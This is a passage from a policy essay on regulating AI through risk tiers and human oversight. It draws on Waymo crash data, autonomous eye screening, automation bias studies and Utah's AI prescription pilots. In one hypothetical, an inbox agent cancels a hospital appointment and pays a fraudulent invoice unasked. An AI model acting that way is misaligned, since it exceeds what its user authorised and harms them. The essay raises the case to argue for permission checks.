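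*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and years. The researchers did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. The raw figures aren't comparable, because robotaxi companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people report only about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the crash reports and kept only the 22% of 736 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

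Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes. At the human rate it would have had about 200, so its rate was 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

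Waymo's more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). The company has an interest in the result, but it releases the data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. The latest of these papers, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the 2025 study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

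Waymo's figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The company says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a reliable comparison. The results also don't apply to other robotaxi companies. Those companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

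The lack of freeway data mattered in November 2026, when California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state said three of the cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. Days later Waymo issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over police hand signals. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault.

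The same month, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether Waymo had stopped its cars from driving past stopped school buses. Waymo had finished installing a software fix a year earlier, but most of the reported incidents came after that, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Cars with a low crash rate can evidently still drive dangerously in ways that haven't yet hurt anyone. The incidents also support the worry that developers who don't know why a model fails can't tell whether they have fixed it.

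Even so, a ban on autonomy would have done a lot of harm. By Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more injury crashes. A safety driver in each car might have prevented some of Waymo's mistakes, but IIHS notes that people who supervise partly automated cars tend to lose concentration and trust the technology too much.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

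Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't treat it in time. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that screens for it without a doctor interpreting the images. A clinic employee photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

The evidence came from a prospective trial that Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff new to retinal photography took the pictures. Specialists judged separate, more detailed images of the same eyes. Before the trial, the company stopped changing the software and set minimum targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

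Among the 819 patients with complete results, the system detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87.4%) and missed 25, about one in eight. It cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). With only 198 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 91%.

In a 2024 randomised trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues, 164 young people with diabetes got either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to a specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the exam, compared with 22% of those who got a referral. If 100 patients have diabetic eye disease and 22 see a specialist, even a perfect specialist will find only 22 cases, while software that screens all 100 with 87% sensitivity will find 87. The comparison is rough because the sensitivity figure comes from adults, but it shows that an imperfect autonomous system can be much better than the care patients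 actually get.

If the law required a person to check each result, most of that advantage would disappear. Primary care staff generally can't read retinal images well enough to overrule the software, and sending every image to a specialist would bring back much of the delay.

The success of one product doesn't justify trusting similar ones. In 2021 Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven retinal screening algorithms on images from almost 24,000 US veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, so the least sensitive one missed about half of the cases.

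### When to allow autonomy

Both systems do a narrow job. IDx-DR screens adults with diabetes for one disease, using one approved camera model, and Waymo's cars drive only in mapped areas of certain cities. These limits make it much easier to test the systems on the cases they will handle.

Developers also tested IDx-DR on real patients and Waymo's cars on real roads. Waymo expanded city by city, starting with Phoenix in 2020, then San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, and it also tested cars with human supervisors. Assessors then measured the outcomes that matter, which were crashes for the cars and a specialist's judgement of the eye for IDx-DR. A multiple-choice benchmark about driving or eye disease would have provided none of this evidence.

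These cases are a good reason to change the proposal. High-risk uses should start with human oversight, and a regulator should be able to lift the requirement when a provider shows that the system, working alone in that use, does at least as well as people do now. The permission should cover only the conditions in which the provider collected the evidence, so a good record on city streets wouldn't qualify a robotaxi for freeways. Other robotaxi companies would have to disclose their mileage before they could qualify.

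A track record doesn't guarantee how a system will handle new cases, as Stanovsky and colleagues would probably object. But a human operator offers no guarantee either, and an absolute ban would rule out a safer system even after years of evidence. The triage assistant doesn't yet qualify for an exemption because, in the invented results, it judged only 83% of real notes correctly, and nobody has compared its mistakes with those of nurses working alone.

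### Coarse tiers and convenient descriptions

Two tiers leave a large gap between requiring a warning label and requiring a human to check every output. Ebers similarly criticizes the AI Act for relying mostly on a fixed list of typical high-risk uses instead of assessing each system's risk. Software that finds duplicate records can be classified as high-risk because of the sector that uses it, although the provider can apply an exemption. A robot that talks to elderly people every day may fall outside most of the rules because it isn't a medical device, even though it could affect their mental health.

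Ebers adds that legislators gathered little evidence on which uses cause harm, and calls the categories "largely arbitrary". The Act also gives no weight to a system's benefits when classifying its risk. EU medical device law, by contrast, lets a manufacturer justify some risks by showing that the benefits outweigh them. This matters for systems like IDx-DR, whose missed cases look much worse if nobody counts the patients who would otherwise go unscreened.

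Assessing every system individually would be more accurate, but it would bring back much of the work the two-tier proposal is meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to set the starting tier from a list and let providers or regulators present evidence for moving a product to the other tier. Extra tiers would help less, because each one adds another boundary to argue about.

Providers will also try to get their products into the lower tier by changing how they describe them. The triage company could rename its assistant a "note summariser", which is on the December list of lower-risk tools, and have it print alarming symptoms in red. If nurses then used the red text to decide who went first, the product would still be doing triage. The official should therefore look at sales material, staff training and records of actual use rather than the product's name. Ebers notes that under the AI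 Act, a provider that claims an exemption from a listed category has to prove and document it. The provider is the right party to do this because it has most of the relevant information, though Ebers sees the requirement as a burden on harmless tools.

### Models with many uses

A general-purpose model has no single use to classify as high-risk or lower-risk. The same chatbot may write a birthday poem, explain a contract and advise someone with chest pain. Ebers points out that this makes it difficult, perhaps impossible, to set precise standards for the model's risks. The AI Act instead presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ebers objects that risk also depends on the training data and the context of use, and that smaller models can be just as dangerous.

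Stanovsky and colleagues suggest that regulators write hierarchies and decision trees for models with several uses, but they don't provide one. A simple version might ask these questions about each product built on the model:

1. Does the provider or deployer offer it for a high-risk use? If so, the high-tier rules apply to that use.
2. Do records show that many people use it that way anyway? If so, the provider must block the use or meet the high-tier rules for it.
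3. Can it take actions that nobody can undo? If so, a person must approve each of those actions, unless the regulator has lifted the requirement.
4. If all the answers are no, a warning is enough.

This works well for the triage assistant and the e-mail product, even though they run on the same model, but much less well for a general chatbot. If 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had each asked one serious medical question a week, and a professional had spent five minutes checking each answer, the checking would have taken more than 10,000 full-time staff. Blocking medical questions would make the checking unnecessary, but it would also deprive people of useful answers, and software can't always distinguish a medical question from a request for help with a novel. The two-tier proposal has no good solution to this problem. The realistic alternatives are warnings, close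 monitoring and limits on particular kinds of answer.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, can move between tiers during a job. Suppose the provider turns its e-mail product into an agent that can also reply, delete messages and pay bills. A user asks it to "deal with my inbox", and within a minute it has summarised a newsletter, cancelled a hospital appointment and paid a fraudulent invoice. Sorting the whole product by its stated purpose would miss the difference between these actions. The official should instead sort the agent's permissions, so that the agent can summarise messages freely but has to ask the user before it cancels an appointment or sends money.

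## Designing human oversight for high-risk uses

Because the triage assistant is high-risk, the official has to specify how hospital staff must oversee it. Stanovsky and colleagues leave most of this open, but they call for research into interfaces that keep an expert engaged and prevent rubber-stamping. The official also needs to know whether having a person check the assistant would make triage more accurate. It might not, because people miss many of an AI's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right.

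### Forms of oversight

A nurse can approve each suggestion before it affects a patient, or review only the cases where the assistant has low confidence. Doctors can check a sample afterwards, and a manager can have the power to switch the assistant off. The table shows the estimated staff time each arrangement would take at the hospitals, which together see about 550 emergency patients a day. The estimates assume that checking a suggestion takes two minutes and reviewing a case in full takes five.

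| Form of oversight | Staff time per day | Delay for patients | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each suggestion | 18 hours | 2 minutes for everyone | Staff may stop looking carefully |
| Review the least certain 10% | 4 to 5 hours | 5 minutes for one patient in ten | Nobody sees confident mistakes |
| Review 11 cases a day afterwards | 1 hour | None | Too late for the patients in the sample |
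| Power to stop the assistant | Almost none until someone uses it | None until then | Someone has to notice the problem, and staff must be able to work without the assistant |

Delays can be much longer at busy times. If ten patients arrive together and one nurse checks every suggestion, the last patient waits 20 minutes for a decision.

Reviewing exceptions takes less time, but it works only if the assistant tends to mark its wrong judgments as uncertain. The official can check this on the 500 real notes from the provider's tests, of which the assistant misjudged 85 (17%). If it marked only 40 of those 85 as uncertain, a nurse who reviewed only exceptions would not see the other 45.

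Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, object to the EU's reliance on human oversight partly because of such costs. AI systems often produce too many outputs for anyone to check each one, samples seldom include rare failures, people react slowly, and experts are expensive to employ for dull checking. They conclude that oversight helps only when faults recur and somebody spots the pattern. That conclusion is too pessimistic for a hospital, where a nurse sees every patient anyway, but they are right about rare failures. If one suggestion in 20,000 is fatally wrong, a monthly sample of 325 notes has less than a 2% chance of including one.

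### When approval reduces errors

Suppose an AI system makes errors at a rate e. The overseer catches a share c of those errors and wrongly overrules a share w of the correct outputs. The final error rate consists of the errors the overseer missed and the errors the overseer added:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than e only if **e·c > (1 − e)·w**.

Suppose the provider improves the triage assistant until it misjudges only 2% of the 200,000 patients a year, and the nurses catch 60% of its errors. Whether the nurses' review reduces total errors then depends on how often they overrule the assistant when it is right.

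| | Nurses overrule 1% of correct suggestions | Nurses overrule 1.5% of correct suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the assistant | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Errors the nurses correct | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Errors the nurses add | 1,960 | 2,940 |
| Errors left | 3,560 (1.78%) | 4,540 (2.27%) |

In the second case, the patients would have been better off without the nurses' approval. The break-even point is about 1.2%, or one wrong intervention for every 82 correct suggestions.

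The condition also has a simpler form, which is that more than half of the overseer's changes must be right. In the first case 55% of them are, and in the second 45%. The official can measure this by asking other doctors to judge a sample of the cases in which nurses overruled the assistant. (This assumes that nurses who change a wrong level choose the right one. With five levels of urgency, they sometimes won't.)

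Approval is easy to defend for now, but it becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the AI improves. The present assistant is wrong about 17% of the time, so nurses who caught 60% of its errors could overrule up to 12% of its correct suggestions and still reduce errors overall. If the error rate were 0.2%, the same nurses could overrule only about one correct suggestion in 830.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but they aren't. Suppose the nurses in the second case correct only errors that give patients too low a level, and add only errors that give patients too high a level. If a level that is too low does five times as much harm as one that is too high, the nurses remove 2,400 × 5 = 12,000 units of harm and add 2,940. Their approval then prevents much more harm than it causes, even though the number of errors rises. But moving some patients up the queue makes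 others wait, so the official should still count both kinds of error.

### The accuracy of people and AI together

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribed such oversight. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm and point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their oversight would work, and to submit it to public review, before adopting an algorithm.

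Two years later Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate. This fits the condition above, since someone who is worse at a task than the AI will usually struggle to tell which of its answers are wrong.

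The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so few of them used modern language models. More recent trials with doctors have had similar results. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose written cases with either a specially designed AI assistant or conventional resources. Those with the assistant scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for the others. The AI alone scored 90%, although the difference between it and the assisted clinicians wasn't statistically significant. The trial supports giving clinicians the assistant, but it provides no evidence that adding a clinician makes the AI more accurate.

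Microsoft reported a much larger gap in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, works like a panel of doctors who discuss a case, ask questions and order tests. According to Park (2026), a Korean news report on the study, it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. Generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. If a doctor who was right 47% of the time overrode the system whenever the two disagreed, the final diagnosis would also be right only 47% of the time.

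These cases were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish what would happen to patients. Nobody had to examine a patient or work out which symptoms the patient had forgotten to mention. In the British chatbot trial, models that did well with a complete written scenario did much worse when ordinary people supplied the information. Park also reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals normally give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. Until that study has results, the *Science* study is a reason to doubt that a generalist's approval would improve diagnoses, but it is weak evidence that the system could safely work alone.

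### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This bias lowers c in the condition above.

In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether errors in AI advice would mislead 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Every doctor could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but for half of the doctors the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, so their training evidently didn't protect them. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the bad advice lowered scores on each by about 23 percentage points.

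Experience helps people somewhat in resisting bad AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists answered correctly about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so even they followed many of the bad suggestions.

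People also adopt an AI's biases. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and memberships hinted at the candidates' race. Without AI advice, participants showed little racial preference. When the researchers supplied severely biased recommendations, participants followed them about 90% of the time.

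Other overseers trust AI too little, which tends to raise w. Both problems appeared in a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which a borrower decides how much money to return. They used the results to train a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, and a "fair" AI, which ignored both.

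Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair, either alone or with advice from one of the AIs. Those who got advice were told which kind of AI it came from. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well. They followed both kinds of AI about equally often, but not very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

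The advice still affected whom they chose. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias. Oversight failed to stop the generic AI's discrimination, although the professionals knew about it and rejected much of the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an AI's advice, and think people override the advice partly to suit their own preferences.

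The stakes were a few euros, and adding up numbers is not much like a real job, so the size of these effects may not carry over to real hiring. The result still counts against a rule that relies on human approval to prevent discrimination. A low rate of agreement with the AI might look like evidence of careful oversight, but it wasn't in this experiment.

### A success in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial shows that people and AI can work well together. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which AI software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

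In 2025 Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported that the AI-supported group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the other group, and needed 44% fewer readings. The false-alarm rate was only slightly higher, at 1.5% against 1.4%. Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. A 2026 follow-up in *The Lancet* therefore counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its aim of showing that the new procedure was no worse.

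The arrangement probably worked because the radiologists were already good at the task and the AI mainly showed them where to concentrate. They still looked at every scan, and the software saved time by dropping the second reading for low-risk scans. In triage, the equivalent would be that one nurse assesses every patient and the assistant picks out those who need a second opinion.

However, the trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI's own performance.

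### Loss of skill

People who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the centres introduced it and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

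The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The follow-up covered only the first few months with AI. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the loss is real, less experienced staff might be more vulnerable to it.

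A nurse who has lost the habit of judging urgency will catch fewer of the assistant's errors. The hospital will also find it harder to switch the assistant off, because the staff who take over will be out of practice. Regular shifts without the assistant would probably help, and would let the official see how well nurses currently do alone. Nobody has established how many such shifts would be enough.

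### Rubber-stamping and blame

Overseers can end up rubber-stamping outputs, or approving them without examining them, because of automation bias or because their employers allow too little time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine claims.

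Some overseers have enough time but little power. In 2023 the news outlet STAT reported that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, another US insurer, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Staff who strayed from the target risked dismissal. The company said the algorithm was only a guide. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so an employee who met the target could hardly change the length of the stay.

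The person with formal control may also take the blame for failures caused by other people's design decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving and had not designed the system to alert the safety driver.

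Federal investigators blamed both the driver, who had been looking at a phone, and Uber's poor safety culture. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had relied on one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours and react within seconds. A law that only requires "a human in the loop" would permit the same arrangement.

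### Remedies

One way to reduce automation bias is to have overseers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In Kenya, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied an AI tool that checked clinicians' decisions as they entered them and warned of possible mistakes. Across almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The clinics' owner and OpenAI, which supplied the model, ran the study together, so both had an interest in the result. The study also didn't test whether it matters that clinicians decide before seeing the AI's view. Everett and colleagues did test this in their trial, and found no significant difference between clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, who scored 82%, and those who saw it first, who scored 85%.

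Answering first probably helps most when the AI is wrong, and it was seldom wrong in that trial. If nurses spent five minutes assessing every patient before looking at the suggestion, the hospitals would need 46 hours of staff time a day instead of 18. A compromise would be to require nurses to answer first for a random tenth of patients, which would also give the official a steady estimate of the assistant's error rate.

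Planting errors shows whether overseers are paying attention. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. Laboratory work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues suggests why it is useful. People missed 7% of targets when half of the simulated bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% of bags did. Overseers of an accurate AI likewise see few errors. Wolfe's team later found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses.

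For triage, the software could show a nurse an old note with a wrong suggestion and reveal the test as soon as the nurse responded. If the nurses caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The planted errors have to resemble the assistant's real ones, or the estimate will be misleading.

Laboratory medicine has long limited caseloads. US rules allow a technician to examine at most 100 slides of cells in 24 hours, and require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that technicians call normal. Little evidence supports any particular limit on checking AI outputs, so hospitals would have to find their own. They could compare how many planted errors nurses catch early and late in a shift, and set the limit at the point where nurses start to catch fewer.

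Overseers also need permission to disagree. In follow-up interviews and workshops, the professionals in the European Commission experiment put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The hospitals should state in writing that a nurse may reject any suggestion, and that managers may not set targets for how often nurses agree with the AI. Nobody seems to have tested this remedy in a trial, so the evidence for it comes from interviews and cases like UnitedHealth's.

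The hospitals can check whether nurses use this authority by measuring override rates. In Poland, staff at job centres could change the category that software had assigned to an unemployed person, and they did so in 0.58% of cases. Such a low figure could mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was checking. It becomes useful once the official knows the AI's error rate. If the triage assistant is wrong 2% of the time and nurses override only 0.2% of its suggestions, they can't be catching more than a tenth of its errors.

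High override rates aren't necessarily good either, as the European Commission experiment showed, so the official should also ask what share of the overrides were right.

### Utah's schedule for AI prescriptions

Oversight doesn't have to stay the same for the life of a product. In October 2026 the US state of Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. Doctors' involvement then decreases in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes:

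| Stage | Doctors' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | None announced |

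To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, that clinicians handle any medicine that isn't applied to the skin, and that the state gets monthly reports.

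The schedule puts the expensive checking where the uncertainty is greatest, but the first threshold is a weak test. A system whose prescriptions doctors would reject 8% of the time in the long run would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 patients. The doctors also see the AI's prescription before deciding what they would prescribe, so automation bias may raise their agreement. Asking them to write their own prescription first would be a better test and wouldn't cost much for 100 patients.

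By the rule of three, 500 patients without a serious adverse event would only rule out rates above about 1 in 170. That may be enough for acne creams, whose serious side effects doctors already know to be rare, but it would be far too little for triage. The monthly sample also has a 90% chance of missing any single dangerous prescription. The state is relying on patients to report side effects and on doctors to examine those cases.

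Utah set stricter thresholds for a pilot in which the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a doctor reviews the first 250 requests in advance, and the doctor's rate of agreement with the AI's decisions must exceed 98%. Doctors review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. The pilot can move to monthly samples only after meeting both thresholds. The system must also pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person.

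Doctors have criticised the programme. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter about an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic renews prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce defended the state's safeguards the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* had found the safeguards meaningful but the pre-launch evidence limited, and had called for independent evaluation and public reports on performance. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports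 that by October the state had approved three more pilots, all of which could eventually run without human review.

An official could adapt the schedule for triage. Nurses would approve every suggestion until audits showed that their overrides no longer reduced harm, both overall and in a separate count for infants. The official should also require nurses to resume approving each suggestion if the provider replaces the model or the monthly error count sets off the alarm.

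### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

Even if the audits eventually showed that the nurses' overrides do more harm than good, there would still be good reasons to keep people in charge, though not necessarily to have them approve every suggestion.

Patients who are harmed are owed an explanation, and someone has to be responsible for giving it. If no one at the hospital is responsible for triage, the hospital can blame the provider, and the provider can blame how the hospital used its product. A named doctor with access to the records can at least find out what happened and make sure the hospital acts on it. That doctor should not be legally liable for faults that only the provider could have prevented.

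Companies can also be held accountable without a person approving each output. Utah's contract for the acne pilot, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim legal liability for harm from the system's outputs. Kretschmer and colleagues would rely mainly on this kind of liability because it gives companies a reason to know what data they used and how to correct the system. But court cases can take years, and patients need someone who can act immediately.

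A right of appeal gives people that chance, and it can improve accuracy even where routine approval doesn't. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 (2%) wrong. If half of the people it wronged appeal, and 1% of the others do too, there will be 100 justified appeals and 98 unjustified ones. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrules 1.5% of correct decisions would fix 60 errors and add one or two. If the same reviewer checked all 10,000 claims, they would fix 120 errors and add 147. Appeals work better because about half of the decisions that reach the reviewer are wrong, and because the people affected often have information that the software lacked.

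Appeals depend on people knowing that they have been wronged and being well enough to complain. An unconscious patient can't appeal against a low triage level, but relatives sometimes can. In 2024, English hospitals began introducing Martha's Rule, which gives patients and families the right to request an urgent review. The triage assistant would need a similar right of review, with a nurse who reassesses anyone who says they are getting worse.

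The ability to stop the system matters most when it fails in many places at once. A person can recognize when to stop it without being better than the AI at individual cases. A nurse who judges urgency less accurately than the assistant can still notice that it has given every patient since midnight the same urgency level. But a nurse in one hospital may see only a few of the errors, so whoever can order a suspension under the monitoring plan needs reports from all the hospitals and the authority to stop the assistant everywhere. The hospitals should also keep enough nurses practiced in triage without the assistant to take over while the provider finds the fault.

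## Warning users of lower-risk systems

The e-mail summariser is in the lower tier, so its provider may sell it without having anyone check its output. Under the two-tier proposal it needs a warning, and the official has to decide what the warning should contain and whether it is enough.

### The duties in the lower tier

Stanovsky and colleagues want users to learn from a label how a product may fail and then choose for themselves, as they do with cigarettes or sugary food. An honest label must also include a statement that the provider can't fully prevent these failures. The January 2025 version calls for predefined labels on the output and suggests displaying them on a website's home page or a product's casing. The December version mentions warnings, disclaimers and safety indicators, and uses a US law on household chemicals as its model. Neither version specifies the wording.

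Cigarette warning labels are based on decades of research into the effects of smoking. A comparable label for an AI product would need evidence of how and how often the product fails, which comes from testing and monitoring. A regulator who believed that test results predict nothing about use could only warn that the product may fail in unpredictable ways, which is equally true of a spam filter and an AI tax adviser. The lower tier therefore depends on testing more than Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge.

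### Chemicals, cigarettes and Proposition 65

Under the Federal Hazardous Substances Act of 1960, the label on a household chemical has to grade the danger. "Danger" marks products that are extremely flammable, corrosive or highly toxic, and "Warning" or "Caution" marks lesser hazards. The label must also name the main hazard, such as "Vapor harmful", and explain how to avoid it, for example by wearing gloves when using a drain cleaner. By contrast, the warning "AI can make mistakes" doesn't identify which mistakes users should look for.

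The evidence on cigarette labels is mixed. Stanovsky and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Sunday Azagba and Mesbah Sharaf, who found that after Canada introduced graphic warnings, the odds of being a smoker fell by about 12% and the odds of trying to quit rose by a third. In a footnote, they also cite a 2005 letter by Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, who called the labels "useless" in its title and objected that what smokers say about a label is poor evidence of what they do.

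Later randomised trials measured behaviour. In 2016 Noel Brewer and colleagues reported on 2,149 American smokers who had either pictorial or text-only warnings on their packs for four weeks. By the end, 5.7% of the pictorial group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group. In a smaller, three-month trial that David Strong and colleagues published in 2021, graphic packs made smokers think worse of cigarettes but didn't change how much they smoked. Pictures probably help a little, but the first trial didn't test whether a text warning is better than none.

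Warnings also wear off. Ron Borland and colleagues followed smokers in four countries for five years and found that every kind of warning lost some of its impact, though larger and graphic ones kept their impact longer. AI warnings may wear off faster, because every cigarette does some harm but most AI outputs are fine. If 99 summaries in 100 are accurate, users will learn from experience that they can ignore the warning.

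In California, warnings about chemicals are almost everywhere. Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals linked to cancer or reproductive harm. A missing warning can cost a business up to $2,500 a day, and private parties can sue, but an unnecessary warning costs almost nothing. Businesses have therefore put up signs in car parks, hotels and coffee shops. The sign can look the same whether the risk is just above the legal threshold or a thousand times higher, so it doesn't help customers choose the safer of two products.

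The law seems to have influenced companies more than customers. In interviews that Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues published in 2025, about three-quarters of 32 manufacturers and retailers said the law had led them to reformulate products. Something similar happened in Chile, which since 2016 has required black warning labels on food high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Marcela Reyes and colleagues found that the share of products over at least one of these labeling limits fell from 51% to 44% soon after Chile's law took effect.

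In both cases a company could remove the warning by improving its product. A label that applies to everything built with deep learning gives companies no such incentive to improve, because a company that halved its error rate would have to display the same words. A regulator could fix this by requiring companies to put a measured error rate on the label, or by letting a company drop a particular warning once an audit shows that it has fixed the problem.

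### Experiments with AI disclaimers

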